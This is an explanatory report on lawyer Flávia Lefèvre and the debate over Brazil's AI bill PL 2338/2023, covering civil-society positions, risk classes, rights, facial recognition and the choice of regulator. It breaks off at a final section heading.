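# Flávia Lefèvre and Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

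## Who is Flávia Lefèvre, and what is on record from her about the AI bill?

Flávia Lefèvre Guimarães is a Brazilian lawyer who specialises in consumer and digital law. She worked for consumer organisations from the late 1990s and later sat on public bodies that advise on telephone and internet services. PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, or bill) would give Brazil a general law on artificial intelligence. The Senate approved it on 10 December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, has had it since March 2025. Civil-society groups have argued about the bill largely through the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (roughly, the Network Rights Coalition), a digital rights alliance. Lefèvre has sat on the council of Intervozes, a media and communication collective that belongs to the coalition.

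### From consumer law to internet governance

The fullest account of her early career is a CV she signed on 14 January 2011, which is on the website of CGI.br, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee. She earned both her degrees at the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo. Her master's dissertation, defended in November 1997, was about the procedure courts use to disregard a company's separate legal identity, and her book on the same problem in consumer law came out in 1998. In 1999 and 2000 she ran the legal department of Idec, a consumer-defence institute. From 2001 she was legal consultant to Proteste, another consumer association, and for some of those years she also taught consumer law at the São Paulo bar's training school. From February 2006 to February 2009 she held a consumer seat on the advisory council of Anatel, the telecommunications regulator.

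The papers she brought to Congress are also about telecoms. *Direito à Informação, Vinculação da Publicidade e Telemarketing em Telecomunicações* (Lefèvre Guimarães, 2012), for a Chamber hearing on 15 May 2012, starts from Article 21 of the constitution, which makes telecommunications a responsibility of the federal government and lets it run the services itself or contract them out to companies. She concluded that they are public services and that the state has to guarantee access to them. *Problemas de qualidade da Telefonia Móvel* (Lefèvre Guimarães, 2017), which she presented to the Chamber's consumer committee on 8 August 2017 at a meeting on the poor quality of mobile phone service, opens with the same article.

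Her most developed argument dates from 8 May 2018, at a Senate hearing on a bill to rewrite the general telecoms law. The existing law barred leaving an essential service with universal-access duties to the lightly regulated private regime alone. The bill would have allowed even an essential service to be left to that regime alone, provided it carried no universal-access duties. Lefèvre Guimarães (2018), in *PLC 79/2016*, called the change unconstitutional. She also objected to how the bill treated "reversible assets", the exchanges, cables and other equipment that return to the state when a telephone company's concession ends. Companies could convert their concessions into simpler authorisations, and Anatel would work out what they owed in exchange. Lefèvre doubted that anyone had the figures to do this, and cited the federal audit court, which had found inconsistencies in the asset lists.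 Anatel put the depreciated value of all the assets at about R$17 billion, yet a study by the same agency had valued the access and transport networks alone at R$74 billion in 2014.

Lefèvre argued that the ministry and Anatel had never properly used their existing powers, which was her reply to the possible objection that the old law was holding back investment in broadband. Instead of the reform bill, she wanted a single public-service regime for telecoms, with regulated subsidies from profitable services to poorly served areas, a leading role for the state company Telebrás, and support for community networks.

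By then she was also on CGI.br, which has overseen the governance of Brazil's internet since 1995 and sets guidelines for registering .br domain names. Four of its 21 seats belong to non-profit organisations, known in Brazil as the third sector, and the others go to government, business and academia. The non-government sectors have chosen their own members for three-year terms since 2003, according to a handbook for the committee's elections (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2026).

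Lefèvre held a third-sector seat on CGI.br by June 2016, though it is less certain when she first joined. On 14 June 2016 she presented a CGI.br resolution on data caps for fixed broadband at a Chamber hearing on the subject (Lefèvre Guimarães, 2016, *Bloqueios do Acesso à Internet*). She gave her titles as civil-society representative on CGI.br and vice-president of Anatel's advisory council, so she had returned to that council or stayed on it after 2009. Her name also appears in CGI.br's minutes, *Ata da Reunião de 24 de junho de 2016* (2016), *Ata da Reunião de 15 de dezembro de 2017* (2017) and *Ata da Reunião de 23 de Agosto de 2019* (2019). The last meeting at which CGI.br (2020) recorded her took place by video on 3–5 April 2020. A new term had started by late August, and CGI.br's *Ata da Reunião de 28 de Agosto de 2020* (2020) shows four other people in the third-sector seats.

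The source readers are likely to find first is *Flávia Lefèvre*, a short, undated profile from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation. It describes her as civil society's representative on CGI.br and a member of the Intervozes council. Other people held the CGI.br seats by August 2020, so the profile is probably older than that, and it doesn't show whether she is on the Intervozes council today.

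### The coalition and her link to it

The coalition grew out of Marco Civil Já!, a campaign for the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 law on online rights and duties. After the law passed, a broad group of organisations decided to keep working together, and in 2016 they issued a joint declaration on online rights. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2023) reported 56 member organisations in July 2023, while the July 2026 handbook lists 43. The handbook's list includes campaign groups such as Intervozes and Artigo 19, research centres (InternetLab, Data Privacy Brasil), university laboratories, Wikimedia Brasil and Idec.

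The coalition's four standing causes are universal internet access, privacy and data protection, freedom of expression online, and a strong CGI.br. AI is not named among them, but the coalition counts it among the debates it has joined. Before the AI bill existed, between 2018 and 2020, it campaigned for Brazil's general data protection law and for the creation of ANPD, the authority that enforces it. It has also joined other organisations in a campaign to ban facial recognition from public security. It has a working group on AI, and a CV on the federal government's site, gov.br, lists the lawyer Cynthia Picolo as the group's coordinator from 2021.

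It is less clear how the coalition agrees on a position. According to the handbook, its members work "in a horizontal and collaborative way", but the handbook's description of the coalition includes no vote, quorum or procedure for dissent. A text in the coalition's name may therefore have the active support of all its members, or only of a working group whose draft nobody opposed. Either way, the parties to the text are organisations, and a person on one organisation's council may not have seen it.

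Lefèvre's link to the coalition is through Intervozes. Her time at Idec ended some sixteen years before the coalition's founding declaration, and Proteste is not among the 43 members. Intervozes and the coalition are closely tied. When Bia Barbosa of Intervozes took a third-sector seat on CGI.br in August 2020, she told the committee that she would represent both Intervozes and the organisations in the coalition, according to CGI.br's minutes. No similar statement by Lefèvre about her own term is on record.

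### The bill's route through Congress

Congress began with a different bill, PL 21/2020, which rested on general principles. The Chamber passed it in September 2021. In 2022 the Senate appointed a Commission of Jurists, a group of legal experts, to draft a replacement for the AI bills then pending. The commission took evidence in public, including at an international seminar on 9 June 2022 that opened with a panel on democracy and fundamental rights (Senado Federal, 2022). The commission's other panels covered civil liability and the choice of a regulator.

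Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the jurists' draft as a bill (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, 2023). Isabela Kalil, in *Antropologia da regulação algorítmica*, a study of the disputes over the bill, considers it the most consolidated attempt at a legal framework for AI in Brazil. The Senate gave it to a temporary committee on AI, the CTIA, which revised it during 2023 and 2024. Some of the committee's hearings were on narrow points. Its agendas list how to sort AI systems by risk for 1 July 2024 (Senado Federal, *Pauta da 17ª Reunião*, 2024) and self-regulation for 4 September (Senado Federal, *Pauta da 22ª Reunião*, 2024).

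Senators proposed nearly 200 amendments. The party blocs then reached a deal, and the committee approved the text by a symbolic vote, without counting individual votes. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported that the bill went to the full Senate under an urgency procedure and passed on 10 December 2024. The duties the bill imposes vary with the risk an AI system poses to people and their rights.

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, and a special committee there took it up. Capital Digital (2025) published the requests for hearings. The first, on competitiveness and innovation, proposed speakers from the national industry confederation, an AI business association, the central bank, the OECD and the export agency. Members of the coalition also approached the committee directly. Data Privacy Brasil, for example, submitted *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial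 da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) that September.

On 9 June 2026 Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reported that Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, was postponing the vote until he had talked to the Senate. He had a practical reason to wait, since under the constitution a bill that the second house amends goes back to the first. There was also no final text to vote on, because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still writing his report, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*. By 16 July the vote had moved to after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Startupi's business readers would meanwhile have to follow the electoral court's strict rules for 2026.

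The latest news found on the bill is from 25 August 2026, in the middle of the election campaign, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still named Ribeiro as rapporteur. As of December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the Chamber has returned to the bill since the elections.

### Her record on AI

A limited search of the web and the news under Lefèvre's name found no article, interview, signed letter or hearing contribution by her on AI regulation, including PL 21/2020 and PL 2338/2023. She may still have spoken on the subject or signed a letter, because the search did not cover the full speaker lists and transcripts of the Senate and Chamber hearings, the archives of Intervozes and the coalition, the trade outlets Tele.Síntese, Teletime and Convergência Digital, or her own website. She is not among the four speakers listed by the Senado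 Federal for the Commission of Jurists' panel on civil liability, where a consumer lawyer might have appeared. The four are Anderson Schreiber, Caitlin Mulholland, Nelson Rosenvald and Gisela Sampaio.

The gap may be partly because most of the debate over AI legislation took place after she left the post that gave her a regular public platform. Her four hearing papers date from 2012 to 2018, and her last recorded CGI.br meeting was seventeen months before the Chamber passed PL 21/2020.

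Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023) presents regulation as a way to stop AI from perpetuating structural discrimination. Lefèvre may agree, but her membership of Intervozes is poor evidence that she does. CGI.br has also had trouble keeping its members' positions separate from its own. At the August 2020 meeting, its coordinator, Maximiliano Martinhão, recalled that councillors had sometimes presented their sector's position as the committee's.

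Her telecoms work is not a reliable guide to her view of the AI bill either. In that work, she distrusted a regulator's figures and wanted firm public duties on private companies, so she might have wanted a strict AI law too. But she based her case on Article 21 of the constitution, which makes telecommunications a federal responsibility. The constitution has no such clause for AI, so she would have needed a different legal argument.

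## Which risks should the law control, and which rights should it give?

Lefèvre has made no known statement on AI law, so the arguments about risks and rights come from organisations close to her. In June 2022 Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) sent a submission to the Commission of Jurists. It lists 51 coalition members, including Intervozes and the two consumer groups Lefèvre had worked for, Idec and Proteste. The coalition's executive secretary and the two contacts for its AI working group signed the submission, but Lefèvre did not.

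### PL 21/2020, a law of principles

The Senado Federal's official summary describes PL 21/2020 as a bill of "foundations, principles and guidelines" for developing and applying AI. Article 4 listed foundations such as free competition and consistency with the consumer code. Training an AI system on protected texts and databases would not breach copyright under a principle in Article 5, provided the owner could still exploit the work normally. Article 6 gave public authorities guidelines for any rules they might make later. The bill placed no specific duties on developers and set no penalties.

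In the coalition's view, this would have left a regulator without real powers, because companies had no obligations for it to enforce. In the coalition's August 2023 technical note, Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) added that the bill did not even provide for an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of how a system may affect people's rights and how to reduce the harm. They also criticized the bill for doing nothing to eliminate discriminatory or excessively dangerous uses.

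Article 6, the provision with the clearest practical effect, favoured companies by making fault the basis of liability unless another law provided otherwise. If a bank refused someone a loan because of a defective credit model, that person would have to prove that the bank or the developer had been careless, although even the developer may be unable to explain the model's result. The exception matters here because the consumer code already makes suppliers liable without proof of fault. The coalition acknowledged this, but feared that a special rule for AI would weaken existing protection. It saw no technical reason to treat AI products differently from other products.

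### The coalition's demands in 2022 and 2023

The 2022 submission describes two ways of deciding which systems are high-risk. Legislators can list sectors and uses that count as high-risk from the start, such as software that looks for patterns of disease in health care. Or the law can set out questions for assessing each system case by case. The coalition did not say which it preferred.

It took a much firmer position on bans, proposing to prohibit facial recognition in public spaces, predictive policing, autonomous weapons, emotion recognition and social scoring, and to let the regulator add other uses later. It argued that police systems learn from records that racism has already distorted, and that emotion recognition has no sound scientific basis because facial expressions alone do not reveal what a person feels. It also argued that it would be impossible to hold the operator of an autonomous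 weapon fully responsible for a death.

The coalition also wanted impact assessments early in the design, at the end of development, after any substantial change, before an organisation buys or uses the system, and periodically after that. Affected groups would help to identify the risks, and the public could read the results, except for trade secrets. The coalition warned that without outside scrutiny, the assessments would only formalise decision-making by technical experts. It also asked for rights to an explanation and to human review, and for a law that made opposition to racism a condition of lawful AI.

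The jurists' draft met many of these demands. Azevedo and colleagues called it an "undeniable advance" but proposed new wording for much of it. Their most serious objection concerned policing. The draft classed as high-risk both software that predicts whether a person will offend and software that searches crime data for patterns. A high-risk use is lawful if the operator meets extra duties, so in their view the label would legitimise practices that the law should forbid. They proposed moving both to the list of banned uses.

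The note also proposed giving the public more information. People would have a right to know about systems that others use on them, such as a bank's credit score or a camera in the street. The regulator could audit systems regardless of trade secrets, and could accredit universities and civil-society groups to help. Public bodies would have to publish each system's supplier, price, risks and energy use, and how to contest it. For generative AI, regulators and research centres would have access to training data. Developers would also have to report how many people they employ to label data and moderate content, and what they pay them.

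Azevedo and colleagues were less certain about civil liability. The draft made suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable without proof of fault. For other systems, it presumed that the company was at fault unless the company proved it had been careful. They preferred these rules to those in PL 21/2020, but pointed out that liability would still generally depend on fault. They also worried about a clause that limited each company's liability to its share in the damage, since victims could struggle to establish those shares in a long supply chain. The Senate later abandoned the scheme and left consumer cases under the consumer code.

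On copyright, the coalition's emphasis changed. In 2022 it wanted to keep PL 21/2020's exemption for training data and extend it from texts to images and other works. It cited the Brazilian immunologist Helder Nakaya, who used photographs to train a system that detects a parasite, and argued that having to find and pay every photographer could make such research impossible. A year later, after ChatGPT arrived, the technical note listed intellectual property violations among the harms of generative AI, and the coalition asked for an exemption only for non-profit research. In December 2024 Paula Guedes, from the coalition's AI working group, told Brasil de Fato that digital artists were losing their jobs to AI and that the law had to look at their copyright.

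### How the Senate text classifies AI systems

The Senate text keeps the jurists' method of matching duties to risk. Article 12 lets a developer or deployer make a preliminary assessment of a system's risk before the system goes on the market or into use, so the company makes the first judgement about how much of the law applies to it.

Article 13 prohibits AI uses classed as excessive risk. It bans systems that induce people to behave in ways that harm their health or safety, systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of particular groups, and social scoring by public bodies. It also bans autonomous weapons and systems that use personality or past behaviour to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The coalition had asked for those last two bans in 2023.

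Article 14 lists the high-risk uses, including recruitment, access to education, eligibility for essential public services, medical diagnosis, the administration of justice and border control. Emotion recognition is also listed, although the coalition wanted to ban it. Article 15 allows additions to the list. Palma (2025) explains in a legal opinion on the bill that the SIA, the national system of AI regulators, is responsible for these additions and that ANPD coordinates the system.

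The bill requires an algorithmic impact assessment for AI systems classified as high-risk. Article 25 makes the developer or the deployer responsible for it, depending on their roles in the supply chain. In 2022, the coalition proposed a broader rule, recommending assessments for AI systems in general, with outsiders involved according to the system's reach, purpose or risk. Under the bill's narrower rule, a company that wrongly decides its product is not high-risk skips the assessment that might have exposed the mistake, which may then go unnoticed until a regulator intervenes or somebody complains.

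### The rights of affected people

The rights come in two tiers. Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, a briefing for the Chamber's special committee from August 2025, reproduces the relevant articles. Article 5 gives three rights to anyone affected by an AI system, whatever its risk:

- to know that they are dealing with AI, except where the system serves only cybersecurity or cyberdefence;
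- to privacy and the protection of their personal data;
- to freedom from unlawful or abusive discrimination, direct or indirect, and to the correction of biases that cause it.

Article 6 gives people affected by a high-risk system three more rights. They can demand an explanation of a decision, recommendation or prediction. They can contest the result and ask for a review. They also have a right to human review, subject to the context, the risk and the state of the technology. The company may leave trade secrets out of the explanation, but it must still be sufficient and intelligible. Article 7 requires the explanation to be free, in plain language and provided within a reasonable time. Under Article 11, people can defend these rights before the administrative authority or in court, alone or collectively.

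The jurists' draft went further than the Senate text. It gave the right to an explanation to people affected by any AI system, and the right to contest a decision wherever the effects were legal or otherwise significant. Azevedo and colleagues had praised the draft for extending rights beyond high-risk systems. Under the Senate text, a job applicant rejected by screening software can ask for an explanation because recruitment is on the Article 14 list. A shopper who suspects that a retailer's software has quoted her a higher price than it quoted her neighbour would probably have only the Article 5 rights. She could object to discrimination, but the bill would not entitle her to an explanation that might help her prove it.

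### An example: police facial recognition

Suppose a police force wants to install cameras at a metro station entrance to compare every passing face with those of people wanted by the courts.

PL 21/2020 would not have specifically restricted the system. The police would not have needed a judge's permission or an impact assessment, and the bill gave passengers no right to an explanation. Brazil's data protection law would not have provided these protections, because it exempts data processing done solely for public security. A passenger arrested after a false match could have sued, but would generally have had to prove fault to win a claim against the company that supplied the software.

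Under the Senate text the answer is more complicated. Brasil de Fato used this technology to show how risk depends on use: facial recognition is low-risk when it unlocks a phone and high-risk when it serves mass surveillance in public. But Article 13 places live biometric identification at a distance in public spaces among the prohibited uses, and then makes four exceptions. The police may use it:

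- in a criminal investigation or trial, with a judge's prior permission, if there are reasonable signs that the suspect took part in an offence that is not minor and no other evidence is available;
- to look for victims of crime or missing people, or where there is a grave and imminent threat to life or physical safety;
- to catch someone in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison, if they inform a judge immediately;
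- to recapture fugitives and carry out arrest warrants or other restrictions that a court has ordered.

The last exception probably covers the metro cameras. It targets wanted people, but a camera can only find them by scanning everyone else too. The ban also covers only real-time identification, so the police can still record the crowd and search the footage the next day.

The coalition would ban biometric identification for public security. The wording Azevedo and colleagues proposed covers its use "in real time or in retrospect" and allows no exceptions. They thought the technology's capacity to discriminate was too great for training and human supervision to make it acceptable.

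One of their reasons was that facial recognition makes mistakes. They cited research from 2018 in which commercial systems recognised white men more accurately than Black people and women, and a police trial in Wales in which more than nine in ten of nearly 2,500 alerts pointed to innocent people. Software has improved since the 2018 research, but the high share of false alerts is harder to fix because wanted people are rare in a crowd. If 100,000 passengers include ten wanted people, and the software wrongly flags one innocent passenger in a thousand, it will produce about 100 false alerts and at most ten correct ones.

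Their other reason would apply even if the system made no mistakes. People who know that the state can identify them anywhere may stay away from protests, and images stored in case they become useful can remain on file indefinitely. This is the better argument for a complete ban because it doesn't weaken as the software improves. However, the coalition's wording would also stop the police from using the technology to find a kidnapped child, a problem the note does not address. Many people who dislike surveillance would want an exception for that.

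### What the coalition asked of the Chamber

When the Senate passed the bill, Guedes said that the text secured the minimum and that the Chamber should take up further amendments. In the August 2025 briefing, Coalizão Direitos na Rede said that having a chapter on rights was non-negotiable and asked for changes to four of that chapter's articles.

The coalition wanted Article 5 to give people a right to learn what any AI system can and cannot do. Companies would have to tell users clearly before using their data to train or test a system, and users could refuse. Decisions by any AI system would be open to human involvement and review. The coalition also wanted to widen a rule on plain language for vulnerable groups, so that it would protect children, for example, even when a system that affects them was meant for adults.

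The coalition's proposal for Article 6 would loosen the link between rights and risk classes. The rights to explanation, contestation and human review could apply to any system that had caused harm or posed a demonstrated danger. This would help the shopper in the earlier example, but only after she had produced some evidence of harm. The coalition also objected to a clause that makes the Article 6 rights depend on the state of the art. It argued that nobody should deploy a system that its developers cannot explain even minimally. Yet the coalition's own proposal for human review in Article 5 contains the same condition.

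The coalition's most consequential request concerns Article 8, which requires human supervision of high-risk systems. The Senate text waives this requirement if supervision is demonstrably impossible or would take disproportionate effort, provided the company adopts effective alternatives. The coalition's wording would instead bar the company from putting such a system on the market. In Article 7, the coalition asked only for a reference to the data protection law, and it accepted Articles 9 to 11 unchanged.

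### The burden on developers

FIEMG (2025), the industry federation of the state of Minas Gerais, describes the bill as a regulatory model based on rights. A developer could object to the rights and to the risk lists that trigger them. A list of uses may cover a simple tool that sorts job applications by date along with one that decides who gets an interview, and it may miss a dangerous product that nobody had thought of when Congress wrote the law. The rights also cost money, because a company has to build a way to explain its decisions and pay people to review them. These costs may cancel the savings that led the company to use AI, and a large company can afford them more easily than a start-up.

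The coalition's main answer is that duties should be proportionate, so it supports grading rights by risk. The government made a similar case to the Chamber. Pita, in *Proteção de direitos fundamentais e novas tecnologias de Inteligência Artificial*, praised the text for matching protection to the degree of risk and for its flexibility towards small companies. Article 7, for example, allows a simplified procedure for explanations, based partly on company size. Proportionality is a reasonable defence of the Senate text, but a weaker defence of the coalition's own amendments, which would extend human review to decisions by every AI system, including trivial ones.

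Azevedo and colleagues responded to the complaint that complex models are impossible to explain by saying that many people see the "black box" as a convenient excuse for protecting trade secrets. An auditor can find discrimination without knowing exactly how a model works, by examining the training data or testing the results. They pointed to researchers who had used bots to look for gender bias in the artists that music platforms recommend. Such a test can show that a credit model treats women worse than men, but it can't explain why the bank turned down a particular woman, which she has a right to know under Article 6.

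The coalition's third answer comes from consumer law, Lefèvre's field. Coalizão Direitos na Rede recalled that businesses resisted the 1990 consumer code, but that nobody now questions the change it brought. Companies set up customer service departments and put expiry dates on their products. The comparison suggests that firms can adapt to duties to inform and explain. It is less relevant to Article 8, where the coalition wants to keep some products off the market. The coalition's wording would ban a medical system that was more accurate than doctors but worked too fast for them to supervise, however good the alternative safeguards were.

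## Who should enforce the law?

Lefèvre's most recent known statement about a regulator concerns Anatel and internet access, not AI or digital platforms. On 4 June 2025 she gave a talk in Fortaleza on Norma 4, a 1995 Communications Ministry rule. The rule limits what Anatel can regulate by treating internet connection as a service that runs on top of telecommunications but is legally separate from it. CGI.br's *Nota pública sobre a decisão do Conselho Diretor da Anatel* (2025) records that Anatel's board announced on 3 April that it was revoking the rule.

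Lefèvre (2025), in *Norma 4*, argued that the board had exceeded its powers. The general telecoms law requires Anatel to carry out national telecoms policy, and she took this to mean that Anatel may not make policy. She also argued that only the ministry could revoke its own rule. Yet one article she relied on, Article 214, seems to permit what the board did, because it says that Anatel's regulations will gradually replace the older rules. She read the article as giving Anatel no exclusive power over telecoms rules, but Anatel hardly needed exclusive power to replace this one.

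She also objected that if Anatel took over internet connection, the service would fall outside the multistakeholder governance that the Marco Civil provides for, in which government, business, academics and civil society all have a voice. This, she warned, would make internet regulation less democratic. Her first objection would have little force against an AI law, because Congress itself would be granting the powers. The second could also apply to an AI regulator, though Lefèvre did not say so in her talk.

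### From one authority to a system

Congress could create a new body to enforce the AI law, extend the powers of an existing one, or leave each sector's regulator in charge of AI in its own field. The Commission of Jurists heard evidence on the question in 2022. Its draft provided for a single "competent authority" but left the government to designate it.

A single authority is easy for companies and complainants to find, but it would have to understand medical diagnosis, lending, recruitment and border control. In 2024 the Senate's temporary committee moved to a shared arrangement. The rapporteur's text of 24 April put sector bodies such as Anatel and the central bank under a coordinating authority. That May, the data protection authority, ANPD, proposed itself as coordinator in its submission *PL 2338* (2024), arguing that the right it protects applies in both the public and private sectors.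 The Senate gave it the role, and the shared arrangement became the SIA.

Under the SIA, the body that supervises an AI system would depend on the sector where it is used. The central bank would supervise a bank's lending software. A program that screens job applications has no obvious sector regulator, so ANPD would supervise it as the bill's "residual regulator". ANPD would also write general rules that the central bank and other sector regulators have to follow.

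ANPD's two roles may conflict. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA* (2025) raises the question of how a residual regulator can also set standards for sector regulators. The central bank, for instance, might accept a shorter impact assessment than ANPD thinks adequate. ANPD would then be correcting a body that knows far more about banking than it does.

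### The government's bill

The SIA's legal basis was also weak, because under the constitution only the president can propose laws that create or reorganise certain federal bodies, and PL 2338/2023 came from a senator. A court could have struck down the chapter on the regulator for that reason alone. The government therefore sent Congress a separate bill on 8 December 2025, PL 6237/2025, which sets up a similar system with the same initials.

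Marques Junior (2025), in *Indicação nº 121/2025*, reproduces the bill for the Brazilian bar institute and notes that ANPD has become a regulatory agency. The bill uses the new name, *Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, in which *Agência* replaces *Autoridade*. The change matters because Brazilian law gives regulatory agencies autonomy over their decisions and finances, and their directors fixed terms.

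The Senate text makes ANPD the competent authority, but the government's version places a political body above it, the Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA). The council is made up of the heads of up to five ministries and the head of ANPD. It approves strategic guidelines for regulation, which ANPD and the sector regulators implement. It must consult the rest of the system before approving them, but the advice doesn't bind it.

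ANPD would keep substantial powers. It could issue binding rules on what companies must disclose about their AI, how they carry out algorithmic impact assessments and how they report serious incidents. It would publish the full list of high-risk uses and the regulator responsible for each. It could also accredit institutions to examine data for audits and research. The government's bill protects trade secrets, unlike the coalition's 2023 proposal for outside auditors.

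The sector regulators, and ANPD in its residual role, would do most of the direct enforcement. They could audit a high-risk system, order an impact assessment, move a system into a different risk class and impose penalties. They would also take anonymous complaints. They could add new high-risk uses after an impact analysis and after consulting affected groups and businesses. They could also relax or waive duties within the council's guidelines.

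The arrangement is weakest when the state itself uses AI. ANPD could ask a public body what data its high-risk system was trained on, and could then issue recommendations and technical notes. It might be unable to do more about the police cameras in the metro station, because its full powers as residual regulator cover "economic and social activities" that have no other regulator, and it is doubtful whether policing counts as one. The ministers on the council may also run departments that use high-risk AI, in which case they would be approving guidelines for supervising their own systems.

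Civil society would have an advisory role but no vote. Both bills provide for two advisory bodies. In the government's version, the Committee on AI Regulation and Innovation (CRIA) brings together civil society, business and people affected by AI, and the second committee consists of scientists and other experts independent of the regulated sectors. Both could suggest action, hold debates and give advice, and the government would choose their members by decree. Business wanted a larger role, and an amendment to the Senate bill, described by the Senado Federal, would have given employers' confederations three seats in the SIA.

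Neither version had become law by 1 October 2026, when Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that the Chamber was still discussing PL 2338/2023, with 37 other proposals attached.

### The dispute over Anatel

The coalition's best-known argument about a regulator comes from a different debate. In April 2023 Congress was considering a bill on disinformation and the duties of social media platforms, and Anatel was offering to supervise the platforms. In *Órgão independente de supervisão das plataformas é essencial*, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2023) agreed that they needed an independent supervisor but rejected Anatel. The document is dated 28 August 2023 but was probably written in April, since its footnotes cite pages consulted on 27 and 28 April and it refers to 19 April as "last".

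The coalition first argued that Anatel's mandate doesn't cover platforms, because the general telecoms law confines the agency to telecommunications and platforms are services that run over the network. Lefèvre defended the same distinction two years later. The coalition also quoted an interview for a book on content moderation in which Anatel admitted that it had no power over content.

Members of Anatel's board had claimed that the agency was the only federal executive body already fighting fake news, because it had carried out the electoral court's orders to block sites and messaging apps. They added that Anatel was developing AI to find pirate television boxes on shopping sites. The coalition replied that neither activity showed any expertise in online content or human rights. Anatel does not have to judge a site's content to block it on a court's orders.

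The coalition also criticised Anatel's record. It accused the agency of favouring the companies it regulates and warned that new duties would distract it from extending internet access. It cited the federal audit court's finding that Anatel had no effective control over companies' investment commitments. The coalition also disputed Anatel's valuation of the reversible assets, as Lefèvre had in 2018, though the document does not name her. It put the assets at R$121 billion, using a method it attributed to the audit court and the federal courts.

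Finally, the coalition complained that Anatel had neglected its advisory council, on which Lefèvre once sat. The coalition wanted a new body with administrative and financial autonomy, linked to a multistakeholder council that could make decisions.

Anatel's president, Carlos Baigorri, gave the agency's side at a hearing on social networks on 7 April 2025, transcribed in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025). He compared anonymous abuse online with an old telephone fraud in which callers pretended to have kidnapped a relative and demanded a ransom. The police could not trace the callers because nobody had properly registered the prepaid phones. Congress then passed a law requiring registration, and Anatel used detailed rules and penalties to make the phone companies comply. Baigorri thought a law and a regulator could do the same for social networks.

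Renata Mielli, CGI.br's coordinator, disagreed with the diagnosis. She said the main people spreading disinformation and hate speech in Brazil were well known, down to their addresses and taxpayer numbers. She was more concerned about the algorithms that determine how many people see a post. If she is right, Anatel's success with prepaid phones shows that it can enforce a registration rule, but is little evidence that it could supervise a recommendation algorithm.

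### Do the arguments apply to AI?

The argument about Anatel's mandate is the easiest to answer. Anatel could not claim power over platforms, or over AI in general, under the existing law, but that is no reason for Congress to withhold that power in a new one. ANPD would also need a new law before it could regulate AI that uses no personal data.

Anatel's lack of expertise is still a good argument against making it the main AI regulator, since nothing in its telecoms work prepares it to judge a recruitment system. The argument is much weaker against the role the SIA would give Anatel, which is supervising AI in its own sector. If a phone company uses AI to decide which customers to cut off, Anatel is a sensible choice. The agency already expects to work on AI. Bucco (2026), in *Agenda 2027-2028 da Anatel tem IA, cibersegurança e revisão do STFC*, reported that AI was among the 32 items in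 Anatel's draft regulatory agenda for 2027-2028.

The coalition's worry about overload applies at least as much to ANPD. The agency already enforces the data protection law and has duties under a 2025 law on protecting children online. The AI bill would also have it issue general rules, coordinate the other regulators and oversee every field without one. Unless its budget and staff grow to match, it could neglect its existing duties, as the coalition feared Anatel would.

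The charge of favouring industry matters most for the SIA, because the system depends on sector regulators. The coalition's evidence concerned auctions and telephone exchanges and does not show that Anatel would be lax about algorithms, let alone that the central bank would be. But any regulator that deals with the same few companies for years may come to see problems their way, and under the government's bill it could also waive those companies' duties. ANPD's general rules would offer some protection, as would a strong civil-society presence, but the advisory committees fall well short of the decision-making council that the coalition wanted for platforms.

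### CGI.br's proposals in 2026

CGI.br has supported the shared model and asked to take part in it as a member of CRIA. On 23 January 2026, it approved a note on the government's bill that made this request (CGI.br, 2026). The note pointed out that CGI.br already produces research on AI use, runs public debates and trains people in internet governance, which is much of what the committee would do. The case is reasonable, but the seat would not represent civil society alone, because CGI.br also has government and business members.

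In a second technical note from 2026, on PL 2338/2023 itself, CGI.br endorsed decentralised supervision with ANPD as coordinator. Most of its amendments would help regulators supervise AI. The most basic one would make the preliminary risk assessment in Article 12 compulsory, because CGI.br found it contradictory for a risk-based law to make assessing risk optional. The assessment could be short, and regulators could simplify it further for small companies.

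CGI.br also wanted regulators to be able to act on what a system does, whatever its maker intended. Article 13 bans systems built "with the purpose" of causing certain harms. CGI.br gave the example of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which had produced sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Nobody could easily show that xAI had designed Grok for this, so the ban might not cover it. Under CGI.br's wording, a regulator could prohibit a system if its developer repeatedly failed to stop such uses. CGI.br also proposed a specific ban on AI for making sexual images of people without their consent, and wanted credit scoring on the high-risk list.

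CGI.br would delete the Senate text's four exceptions for live facial recognition. It argued that they cannot work as limits because the cameras would have to be running before any crime took place. It cited a count of 495 active facial recognition projects in Brazilian public security, with about 87 million people potentially being watched. It added that officials in Buenos Aires had used a system meant to find about 40,000 fugitives to obtain personal information on about 10 million people.

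Its replacement is less strict than the coalition's complete ban. After a public consultation, a regulator could allow exceptions for policing and finding missing people, subject to a specific law and control by the courts. That would make the choice of regulator for the police more important.

CGI.br's proposal to delete Article 77 would revive the argument about platforms. The article leaves AI systems that moderate online content to a separate law. CGI.br objected that these systems can damage freedom of expression and that the AI regulator would have no power over them. If the Chamber deleted the article, a member of the SIA would have to supervise the platforms' moderation systems. That would be ANPD unless the platforms had a sector regulator, and under PL 6237/2025 the government decides by decree which sector regulators join the SIA. Anatel could then ask for the role again, and the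 coalition's objections about content and human rights would apply in full.

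## What did companies seek to change, and how did civil society respond?

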